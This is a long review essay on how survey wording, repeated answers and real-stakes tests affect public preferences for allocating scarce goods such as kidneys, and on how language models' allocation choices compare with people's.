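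Asking what is "most fair" is a cue. It doesn't alter the facts, but respondents may take it as a different question from whom they would choose. With this cue, participants gave more tuition aid to parents, nurses and janitors, and less to bankers and 40-year-olds. That looks like a move towards people who are stretched or underpaid, although with so many levels to compare, some of these differences are probably noise. *Do the right thing* suggests why cues might work. In one of its games, players choose between an equal outcome and a more efficient one, and the framing of the choice varies. The paper concludes that generous people are mostly trying to do whatever is morally right, and have no fixed preference for equality or efficiency. If so, a word that hints at what is right could move them a long way. (Morally loaded wording also shifts the medical choices of AI models, according to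 *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026).)

### The missing option of equal treatment

The biggest dispute about framing in this field is over which options people get to choose from. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, and somebody died either way. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

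Visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Awad and colleagues noted that this age preference conflicts with the German government's ethics rules for automated driving, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. They warned of a strong public backlash the day a car sacrifices children, but didn't say that policymakers should follow the public's preferences.

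Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that people expressed these preferences on the Moral Machine website because it gave them no way to ask for equal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should save. Of those choosing between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, and the overall results for this half closely matched those of the Moral Machine. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9 percent chose that answer when the groups were men and women.

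Both figures can be true of the same people. Someone may think a car should ignore sex and also think that, if it has to choose, it should save the woman. The forced choice measures the second view, but readers take it as a measure of the first. This matters in practice for an allocator because a hospital with one kidney and two patients can draw lots, so a survey that leaves out the lottery omits an option the hospital has.

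In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues objected, among other things, that visitors to the website who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves by deciding on the other features of each accident. If enough of them had, the age effect would have vanished. The arithmetic supports this. In Bigman and Gray's survey, 77 percent of respondents chose equal treatment of young and old. If the same share of visitors had ignored age, the effect could not have been larger than about 23 points, but it was 49. Either the visitors held different views from the survey's respondents, or many people who would like age to be ignored use it anyway when they have no better basis for choosing. The second explanation seems more likely to me, because forced choices produced the same pattern in both studies.

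Their second objection was to the framing of Bigman and Gray's own question. Two of the answers said that the car should kill one group to save another, while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. One could just as accurately describe that third answer as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, and fewer people would then pick it. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study, with 843 Americans, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). But for half of the questions, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, and 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law over people who were breaking it.

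Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the website. After their 13 accidents, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 of them moved at least one. Most sliders for sex and fitness ended at or near equality, while those for age and obeying the law did not, which matched the original results. The one clear conflict was over social status, where visitors favoured high-status characters in the accidents but chose equal treatment on the slider. However, the sliders started at an estimate of each visitor's preferences, and people often don't move far enough from a starting point, so this probably biased the results towards the earlier choices.

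One of the two critics has since co-written a paper that complicates his own result. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out that a car told to treat people equally still needs a rule for whom to hit, because ignoring personal features only rules out certain reasons for choosing. They gave 102 people a third option that named such a rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was the most popular, at 76 percent, followed by random choice at 67 percent and alternation at 61 percent. Averaged over the three rules, 90 percent chose the impartial option when the victims differed in sex, 74 percent when they differed in status, and only 41 percent when they differed in age.

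Support for ignoring age was 77, 61 or 41 percent, depending on how researchers described the impartial option. The samples also differed, and the one that gave 41 percent was small, but a designer could find a majority for or against an age-blind car. The description hardly changes the result for sex. The forced choices were misleading about sex and probably about status, but the public does seem to be divided or undecided about age.

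### Offering a lottery for the kidney

Researchers have tried the same change in a survey about allocating kidneys. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 60 people had to choose between two patients in each of 15 cases, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin. If undecided people guess at random when forced to choose, we could predict the first group's answers from the second's, either by dropping the coin flips or by splitting them evenly between the two patients. Neither prediction matched the data. People who would have flipped a coin apparently tend to favor one of the patients when they have to choose.

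Some preferences persist even when respondents can choose a lottery. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares AI models with participants in an earlier study by Chan and colleagues. The participants read about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. They could give the kidney to either patient or leave it to chance, and a majority gave it to the patient who had done nothing to harm their health. The scenario first told them that this patient had been given the kidney because of the other's behaviour, which may have led some of them to agree. Still, the result fits the finding that respondents were less willing to ignore a person's lawbreaking than their sex, and people seem more willing in general to disregard personal traits than past behaviour.

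### Everyone, or only half

People often care whether a health programme reaches everybody. Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, argued that health systems may be unable to set priorities by cost-effectiveness unless they also explicitly consider equity. In the research behind this argument, most people would rather offer a less effective screening test to everyone on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, than spend the same money on a more effective test for half of them.

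Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001), in *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, then varied the share of people each test could reach. The preference for the wider, weaker test was stronger when it covered the whole population than when it covered only half. If the weaker test reaches 50 percent of people and the better one reaches 25 percent, fewer respondents want the weaker test than when it reaches everyone, even though it still reaches twice as many people as the better one.

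Whether this is a framing effect in the strict sense depends on what people care about. If they object to leaving anyone out, they have a reason to prefer a test for everyone to a test for half, and their answers are consistent. But who counts as "everyone" depends on which population the question names. All the Medicaid patients in one state are about half of those in two states of equal size. A respondent who supports a programme described as covering all the patients in one state, but opposes the same programme described as covering half the patients in two, is responding to the description. Tversky and Kahneman report a similar case with vaccines. People liked a vaccine more when it gave full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it worked in half of all cases, although their chance of falling ill was the same.

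Exley and Kessler (2020) found a similar effect with money. People often equalised the part of the payoff they were deciding on, even when this left the totals unequal. It made no difference whether they were adding to what others had or subtracting from it. An allocator's designers could see the same effect if they asked about one good at a time. Respondents who see only tuition aid may split it evenly between two students, even if one already has free housing.

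### How a small shift reverses a decision

Most of the wording effects above are moderate, but their effect on an allocator's decisions may not be, as the two-patient example from the Bradley–Terry model shows. Patient A would gain 20 life-years and had four drinks a day, while patient B would gain 10 and did not drink. With a weight of −0.30 per daily drink, A had a 45 percent chance of being chosen.

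Now suppose that the survey had asked who should be refused the kidney, and that this softened the respondent's view of drinking, as it softened the students' view of the responsibility rule in Gamliel and Peer's experiment. Let the weight on each drink be −0.20 instead:

- Life-years: 0.10 × (20 − 10) = 1.0
- Drinks: −0.20 × (4 − 0) = −0.8
- Sum: +0.2

The odds of choosing A are now e^0.2, or about 1.22 to 1, which gives A a 55 percent chance. A researcher comparing the two surveys would see a shift of ten percentage points. But an allocator that always gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score would, for patients like these, choose B every time under the first wording and A every time under the second.

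The change in wording lowers the penalty for a daily drink from three life-years to two, so it reverses only the decisions where the heavier drinker would gain between two and three extra life-years for each extra daily drink. If A would gain 25 years instead of 20, A would win under both wordings. A large shift in a weight can also leave the decision unchanged. Raising the weight on life-years by 18 percent, the size of the effect in the contraceptive experiment, would move the original sum from −0.2 to −0.02, and B would still win.

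The practical effect of the wording depends on how many real patients fall in the range where it decides the outcome. Designers can measure this by running both sets of weights on the waiting list and counting the decisions that change. The count will be higher if many patients are closely matched, which is also when a tie-breaker is used most.

The effect of wording also depends on the rule for using the scores. If the allocator instead drew lots, giving A a 45 percent chance under one wording and a 55 percent chance under the other, changing the wording would alter only about one decision in ten.

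## Do people repeat their answers, and do they act on them?

Researchers can ask the same person the same question again minutes or days later, which is a simpler test than changing the question's wording. If many people answer differently, an allocator built from a single survey session will sometimes enforce choices that respondents would have reversed within days. People may also answer consistently but act differently when a real decision depends on them.

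### The same kidney choice, day after day

Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose one patient from each pair. Six pairs came up in every session, mixed in with the others. In the larger of the two studies, each of the six appeared twice per session. The researchers varied the order of the features and which patient was on the left to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

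The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years from the transplant and patient B only five, and A was also ahead on everything else except the number of hours each could work afterwards. Participants chose A 99 percent of the time. The other three pairs were contested. In one of these, the first patient would gain ten years, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours, but was obese and had waited only three years. Participants' choices split 53 to 47.

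The analysis of the larger study covers 52 people. They gave their usual answer about 99 percent of the time for the easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent for the contested ones. Only five people never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

These figures make people look a little steadier than they are, because a person's "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who chose all 20 answers by flipping a coin would score about 59 percent on average.

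Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the 53–47 pair, participants averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 percent of the time. Answers were least stable when a participant's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This result is partly circular, because Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Anyone who switches back and forth on a pair will tend to get weights that give its two patients similar scores.

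Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating each person's weights from the other pairs only, and they also found that close calls were less stable. Their study was much larger, with 1,410 participants, but the results cover only the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions, typically about two days apart. On average, these 404 changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The most stable pairs had seven features in favour of one patient and one in favour of the other. People who took more features into account gave less stable answers. The public as a whole may be less consistent than these participants, who were conscientious enough to return for several sessions.

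### Noise or a change of mind?

A person who changes an answer may have made a mistake or may now weigh the features differently. To look for changes in weighting, both teams fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and checked how often those models made the same predictions.

In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of two different people. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because each session's model learned from only 60 answers, while the models of different people used all their sessions and were therefore less noisy. The researchers also simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without mistakes, and their session models agreed only 89 percent of the time. So more than half of the disagreement between a person's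 sessions would have appeared even if everyone had followed a fixed rule perfectly.

Keswani and colleagues found that the models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak, at −0.12. But random mistakes would not produce it, since they are as likely after two days as after eight, so at least some people were changing how they decided.

The researchers then split the participants at the median in two ways, by how stable their answers were and by how stable their models were. The 147 people in the more stable half on both measures began with fairly simple rules and relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. The 153 in the less stable half on both measures kept using many features and shifted the weights between sessions. A rule may become simpler because people have worked out what matters to them, or because they are tired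 of reading about kidney patients. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so they also don't show whether the first answers or the last ones should guide an allocator.

People whose judgments are unstable are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on 80 percent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only five points, but it made more mistakes than the neural network for every group.

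Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time, a model that always predicted their usual answer would still be wrong 20 percent of the time. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more questions passed since training. This is more worrying for an allocator, because a model of such a person's views can go out of date within two weeks.

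### From repeated answers to an error rate

Clayton and colleagues tested whether people repeat their answers within minutes. They reran eight published conjoint experiments from political science, on subjects such as immigrants, housing developments and climate agreements. After five choices, respondents saw the first pair again with the profiles' positions swapped. They picked the same profile 77 percent of the time on average, and between 73 and 81 percent of the time in each experiment. None of the 9,472 people in the whole project reported noticing a repeated question.

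The 77 percent figure and the 86 percent figure for contested kidney pairs measure different things. Boerstler and colleagues got 86 percent by comparing each answer with the person's usual one, whereas Clayton and colleagues got 77 percent by comparing two single answers with each other. If someone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, two of their answers will match with a probability of 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76 percent, which is close to Clayton and colleagues' figure.

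The results for whole groups were much more stable. The eight experiments had estimated 170 effects, and the reruns came close to most of them, with a median correlation of 0.9 between old and new estimates. But agreement between two surveys doesn't rule out a bias they share, and random mistakes in forced choices cause one. Mistakes in rating a patient can cancel out, because some ratings are too high and others too low. But someone who prefers patient A to patient B can only make a mistake by choosing B, so mistakes pull every result towards 50 percent.

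Clayton and colleagues model this by assuming that each person prefers one profile in every pair and reports the wrong one with probability τ. Two answers to the same question match if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

If people agree with themselves 75 percent of the time, this becomes 2τ² − 2τ + 0.25 = 0, and the solution below one half is

τ = (1 − √0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.146

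So about one answer in seven is the opposite of what the respondent prefers. Now suppose that a share p of respondents truly prefer patient A. The survey will record a vote for A from those who prefer A and answer correctly, and from those who prefer B and make a mistake:

observed share = p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ = τ + (1 − 2τ)p

An AMCE is the difference between two such shares. The τ at the front cancels out, which leaves

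observed effect = (1 − 2τ) × true effect ≈ 0.71 × true effect

If respondents repeat their answers 75 percent of the time, a true effect of 20 percentage points will show up as about 14. Researchers correct an estimate by dividing it by 0.71. In the invented kidney survey used earlier to explain the AMCE, being 30 years old rather than 70 was worth 20 points and light drinking was worth 30. With the same repeat rate, the corrected effects would be about 28 and 42 points.

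Drinking still matters one and a half times as much as age, because the correction multiplies both effects by the same number. If all answers are equally prone to error, that error doesn't change the order of the attributes or the ratios between their AMCEs. The shrinkage therefore matters less for a tie-breaker such as the one by Freedman and colleagues, which mostly requires knowing which patient ranks higher. It matters more when designers compare an effect's size with something outside the survey or use the observed shares as lottery odds.

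Bradley–Terry weights shrink too, but less evenly, because errors shrink strong preferences the most. If 95 percent of people truly favour one patient, the survey will show about 82 percent, and the log odds will fall by almost half. If 60 percent truly favour one patient, the survey will show 57 percent, and the log odds will fall by 30 percent.

Researchers can estimate τ even for an old survey that never repeated a question. Some of a respondent's pairs happen to be more alike than others, and people more often give the same answer to pairs that are more alike. Clayton and colleagues plot how often answers agree against the number of attributes that differ between two pairs, then extend the line to zero differences. For all eight experiments, the resulting estimate was close to the one from repeated questions.

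### What the error model leaves out

The model assumes that everyone has a preference about every pair, which is doubtful for questions about fairness. Suppose half the respondents always choose the younger patient, while the other half think the two claims are equal and flip a coin. The survey will show 75 percent support for the younger patient, and people will repeat their answers 75 percent of the time. The corrected figure is then (0.75 − 0.146) / 0.707, or about 85 percent, although only half of the respondents prefer the younger patient and the rest would be content with a lottery. The uncorrected figure is also too high, but by less.

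Repeating a question also catches only the mistakes that respondents make inconsistently. A respondent who misreads "chance of rejecting the organ" as a chance of success will probably do so both times, and her answers will look reliable.

The ranking of attributes is reliable only if people make errors equally often on each one. Suppose 80 percent of people truly favour the younger of two patients who differ only in age, and 75 percent truly favour the lighter drinker of two who differ only in drinking. If people find the age question harder and choose the patient they don't favour 25 percent of the time, the survey will show 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 65 percent, favouring the younger patient. If they make that error only 5 percent of the time on the drinking question, it will show 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.75, or about 73 percent, favouring the lighter drinker. The survey would then rank drinking above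 age, even though age is the stronger consideration.

Clayton and colleagues looked for errors that depend on the pair and found almost none. In one test, two samples judged 48 pairings of news sources and headlines, and the pairings with low agreement in the first sample were mostly not those with low agreement in the second. This seems to conflict with the kidney studies, where agreement depended strongly on the pair. One likely reason is that people have different tastes in news. A pairing that is a close call for one reader is easy for another, so average agreement is similar across pairings, whereas Boerstler and colleagues picked some patients whom nearly everyone would choose. The news test could also have missed moderate differences, because the first sample had about 50 people per pairing, which left a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way on each agreement rate.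 For an allocator that has to decide many close calls, I would trust the kidney studies more on this point.

Errors clearly depend on the respondent. The same kinds of people had low agreement in both samples, and across studies, younger, male and non-white respondents were often less likely to repeat their answers. This can make groups appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two groups both favour younger patients by 30 points. If one group errs 5 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, the measured effects will be 27 and 15 points. Pooled weights will also lean towards the views of whoever answers most consistently.

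Correcting each group separately can change the conclusions. Clayton and colleagues made more than 4,400 subgroup comparisons across the eight experiments. The correction widened about 82 percent of the gaps, narrowed about 12 percent and reversed about 5 percent. For example, Arias and Blair reported in 2022 that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, but after the correction, Democrats were more opposed.

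### Do real consequences change the answers?

People can be consistent in a survey because their answers have no consequences. Hufe and Weishaar (*Just Cheap Talk?*, 2025) tested whether Americans divide money differently when a real person's pay is at stake. They showed 1,602 adults pairs of workers described by gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and earnings. Respondents used a slider to divide each pair's total earnings the way they thought was right.

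For about half of the respondents, everything was hypothetical. The others learned that one of the workers was real and that one respondent's decision would set this worker's pay for a month. The researchers had hired this worker, who would earn between $500 and $5,700 depending on the decision. Respondents didn't know which worker was real, and only about 5 percent guessed correctly when offered $5 for the right answer.

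The two groups gave nearly identical answers. On the five questions that everyone saw, the average share given to the first worker differed by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. The groups also took equally long to answer.

This is good evidence that people don't become more or less generous simply because a scenario is invented. But each decision was unlikely to have real consequences. The second group had about 800 people, so each had roughly a one-in-800 chance of being selected, and then only one of their five to nine decisions would apply. The money also came from the researchers, so respondents gave up nothing by being fair.

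A week later, some respondents answered three of the questions again, mixed in with new ones. Across all the repeated questions, the correlation between old and new answers was 0.61. This figure is high partly because most people agreed about which worker in a given pair should get more. Within a single question, the correlation was 0.33 to 0.41, so people who were unusually generous to a worker the first time were only somewhat more likely to be so again. The survey therefore measures what people think on average better than how one person differs from the rest.

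### Swiss votes on citizenship

Ordinary people rarely decide which stranger gets a scarce good, so researchers have few real decisions to compare with survey answers. A close example is Switzerland, where until 2003 some municipalities put each foreigner's application for citizenship to a secret popular vote. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of the applicant, and anyone with more yes than no votes became a citizen.

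*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with a survey of 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities. The invented applicants varied in the traits listed in the leaflets, such as origin, education, language skills and years in the country. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of five survey designs. They analysed only respondents aged 30 or over who said they had taken part in the real votes.

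In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. No other trait mattered nearly as much. The table shows how far each design's estimates were from the 21 effects in the real votes, and how many respondents accepted every applicant. A sample of students and staff at a Zurich university also completed one of the designs.

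| Survey design | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in a text, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a text, accept or reject | 4 | 17 | 72% |
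| Two in a table, choose one (university sample) | 7 | 28 | not possible |

The best design almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. An average gap of two points between the survey and real effects is a little less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 21 real effects were close to zero, but the survey's estimates of the large effects were also accurate.

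The design most like the leaflets, a short text describing one applicant, showed no significant penalty for origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think people put in more effort when they can compare two applicants. Respondents who accept everyone show no preference between a Turkish applicant and a Dutch one, so a survey full of such people will underestimate every effect. The forced choice, the usual format in kidney surveys, showed the penalty for origin but greatly exaggerated the advantage of long residence in Switzerland. The university sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, so surveying whoever is easiest to recruit can mislead.

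Even the best design badly underestimated how many applicants voters would reject. It implied that they would reject 21 percent of the real applicants, whereas they had rejected 37 percent. This matters less for an allocator with one kidney and several patients, because it needs to know who comes first. But a designer who wants to set a minimum standard for receiving help would need the absolute level of approval.

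### The same employers, eight weeks later

In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) ran the strictest comparison and got the worst result. They sent 3,002 invented applications to German companies that were advertising apprenticeships, one per company. The applicants had typical German or Turkish names. All had finished upper-secondary school, and some had started college and dropped out.

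Eight weeks later, the researchers asked the same companies to take a survey with nearly identical applicants, whom they now described as fictitious. The 480 employers who completed it each read eight applications, each with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and then decided whom to invite.

| Effect on the chance of an invitation | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish rather than German name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
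| Some college rather than none | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

Employers discriminated by name in practice but not in the survey. They also rated college dropouts lower in the survey, although dropouts faced no such penalty in the real applications. Forster and Neugebauer expected survey answers to match real decisions more closely among employers who took their time or who scored low on a test of the tendency to give socially desirable answers, but neither group's answers did. The mismatch also remained when they compared only companies that had taken part in both halves of the study.

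### Why do the three studies disagree?

Part of the answer is that the real decisions were very different. A secret vote on a stranger's citizenship is about as close to a survey as a real decision gets, because the voter reads a few lines, ticks a box and loses nothing by the choice. The respondents who set a worker's pay were in much the same position. But an employer who invites an applicant to an interview spends time on it and may have to work with the person for years. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* draws a similar distinction from psychological theory, which predicts that intentions will match behaviour less well when acting on them is personally risky.

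Employers also had more reason to be careful about what they said. Ethnic discrimination in hiring is illegal in Germany, and the survey went to the email address where the company received applications. The questions used to detect socially desirable answers were about general habits, such as staying objective in an argument. They could easily miss a recruiter who is usually frank but doesn't want to admit to breaking the law. Some recruiters may also discriminate without knowing it, because they skim real applications but read carefully in a survey.

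None of this explains the result for college dropouts, since employers had no reason to pretend to dislike them. The survey showed eight applicants side by side, whereas each real application competed with whatever else arrived that week. The side-by-side format may have drawn attention to an unfinished degree. An attribute can look more important in a survey because the survey makes it easy to compare.

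The public's answers about kidneys resemble the Swiss votes more than the hiring decisions, because respondents judge strangers and have nothing to gain. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check it directly because the public doesn't allocate kidneys. The German result is more relevant to surveys of people who allocate as part of their job, such as the American teachers who chose which students to help.

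### An accurate survey can be a bad guide

Surveys meant to predict behaviour should be checked against real decisions, but that is the wrong test for surveys meant to show what people consider fair. Forster and Neugebauer point out that researchers developed factorial surveys to study norms and judgments, and recommend keeping them for that purpose. A recruiter who passes over applicants with Turkish names at work but treats them equally in a survey may be hiding a prejudice, or he may sincerely believe in equal treatment and fail to practise it. In the second case, his survey answers reflect his values better than his hiring decisions do.

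In the Swiss case, by contrast, the best survey design matched the votes, but the votes were discriminatory. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, found that an applicant's country of origin affected the outcome more than anything else, including language skills. According to Migration Information Source's *Swiss Court Halts Local Plebiscites on Naturalization*, the country's Federal Court ruled in 2003 that such votes violated applicants' rights to know the reasons for a rejection and to be free from discrimination. *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, by the same researchers, reports that naturalisation rates rose by about 60 percent once elected politicians made the decisions instead.

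An allocator built from the most accurate of the five surveys would have ranked a Turkish applicant below a Dutch one with the same education, language skills and years in the country. Asking the voters again or checking the results against their ballots would not have exposed the problem, because the voters did prefer the Dutch applicant.

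## Do language models make the same allocation choices as people?

The allocators described so far use weights estimated from a survey, but a language model will rank patients without one. If a hospital pastes two patients' descriptions into a chatbot and asks which should get the kidney, the answer will depend partly on age and drinking, even though nobody chose how much each should count. Models mostly agree with people when one patient is ahead on nearly every trait, but they often disagree when each patient is ahead on some traits.

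A model can get the facts right and still do harm if its priorities are left unstated. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), capable models all ranked emergency patients well, but a tool already in use was unsafe by default, largely because of how it turned its assessments into actions. Nobody had specified how to weigh one kind of error against another, and the priorities implied by the models' decisions varied. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that 11 models all favoured justice over three other principles of medical ethics. The models mostly treated justice as equal distribution and less often as priority for greater need, which could disadvantage a patient with a rare and severe disease.

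### Replaying the kidney surveys

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce asked nine language models the questions from three surveys of people. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

The first test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. The researchers gave each model the full set 60 times. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did.

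The models matched people's choices less well when patients differed in how many children they had. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer children in 65 to 92 percent of its answers, depending on the pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose a parent of two over a childless patient of the same age and drinking habits, but split almost evenly between a parent of two and a parent of one when neither drank. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more children when nothing else differed, but departed from most people's choices when age or drinking differed too. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people think about what will happen to the family, while some models give this little weight.

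The second test repeated the 28 comparisons from the survey by Freedman and colleagues. The table shows how often two of the eight patients were chosen: the 70-year-old light drinker with no other illness and the 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission.

| Who chose | 70, light drinker, no cancer | 30, heavy drinker, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 42% |
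| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 | 61% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 53% |

The DeepSeek models chose the younger patient almost regardless of drinking or cancer. They treated age as a strict top tier, which the earlier calculation showed would go against most participants. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave drinking much the same priority. In Penn State University's account of *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Hosseini contrasts this reliance on one factor with the way people balance several. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro ranked all eight patients in the same order as people, and both gave a different order when the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was changed.

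The order also depended on what else was in the conversation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but put age strictly first when each question came in a fresh chat. So two hospitals using the same model for the same patients could get different priorities if one discussed all its patients in a single conversation and the other started a new conversation for each patient. Weights from a survey stay the same from one patient to the next, though they may be wrong.

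The third test used the easy and contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues. Models nearly always agreed with people on the easy pairs. On several contested pairs, most models chose the patient only a minority of people chose. The models gave more weight to years gained and hours of work after the transplant, while people gave more to waiting time and obesity. Going against a majority of 53 to 47 is hardly a moral failure, but a model that picks the same side every time would be more concerning.

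### How rarely the models varied

Across the 14 pairs in the first test, 17.31 percent of people's answers differed from the most common human answer. Eight models differed from their own most common answers between 0.24 and 6.19 percent of the time. A model with a low figure answered consistently, but it could still be making a choice that most people reject. GPT-4o's published figure of 2.98 percent looks too high, since its detailed results imply about 0.1 percent.

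Variation in the human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people, whereas variation in the model figures reflects randomness in one system's output. One person who answered the same question 60 times would vary less than 60 different people would. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison matches how hospitals would use such a system, by putting the same questions to one model repeatedly. This fairly describes the practical problem, but it doesn't mean that the model's answers are unusually consistent compared with any single person's.

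The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, an option people used much more often. Offering other ways to avoid choosing between patients, such as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference.

### What a few thousand human choices repaired

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The researchers had 40 kidney choices from each of 132 people. They fine-tuned four open models on everyone's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and tested whether the models could predict each person's last ten.

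The best of the four, Qwen 3 14B, went from 58 to 77 percent correct, and the others reached 69 to 74 percent. The fine-tuned models came closer to how people, on average, treated drinking and children. Models that had never flipped a coin began to do so when the data included coin flips.

The models learned to flip a coin in some cases, but they did not reliably learn which cases leave people undecided. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

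Including examples in the prompt helped even less. The researchers showed models 20 of one person's choices and asked them to predict that person's next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 57 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58 to 64 percent. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82 percent, so the choices contained enough information for better predictions.

Simpler methods did well in the pooled test too. A decision tree, which predicts a choice through a short series of yes-or-no questions, was right 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than the best fine-tuned model. Similarly, in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), language models that could read participants' explanations of their choices predicted those choices no better than a weighted sum did. Anyone can also inspect a weighted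 sum. In this one, community members gave life-years gained per donor an average weight of 0.37 out of a total of 1.

### Blame without consequences

More recent models behaved quite differently when blame was the only difference between two patients. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They compared these with the participants in Chan and colleagues' study, who had considered two kidney patients, one with an unhealthy habit such as smoking.

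In one part, the patient with the habit had either stopped or continued after the diagnosis. Models and people rated how responsible the patient was for the habit, for the illness, and for not getting the transplant. In another part, the patient had stopped, and the doctor expected this patient to do as well after a transplant as a patient who had never had the habit. Models and people had to give the kidney to one of these two patients or decide randomly.

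| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit (out of 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Responsible for the illness (out of 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Responsible for not getting the transplant (out of 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Unfair to decide by the habit (out of 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Decided randomly | about 29% | 82.6% |

The models assigned about as much blame to the patient with the habit as people did, but they mostly gave both patients an equal chance at the kidney. Among people, 67.6 percent gave it to the patient without the habit.

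This seems to contradict *Who Gets the Kidney?*, where models almost never chose to flip a coin. The option's wording doesn't explain the difference, because in a further test, five models chose "decide randomly" 79 percent of the time and "flip a coin" 74 percent of the time. Hosseini and colleagues point instead to the patients. In the older study, drinking could have been a sign that the transplant would do less good, while in the newer one the doctor had ruled that out. The models' choices therefore fit a rule that counts drinking when it might predict a worse outcome but ignores it as a matter of blame. Many people apparently count it either way. However, only Llama 3.3 was tested in both studies, so part of the change may be due to newer models.

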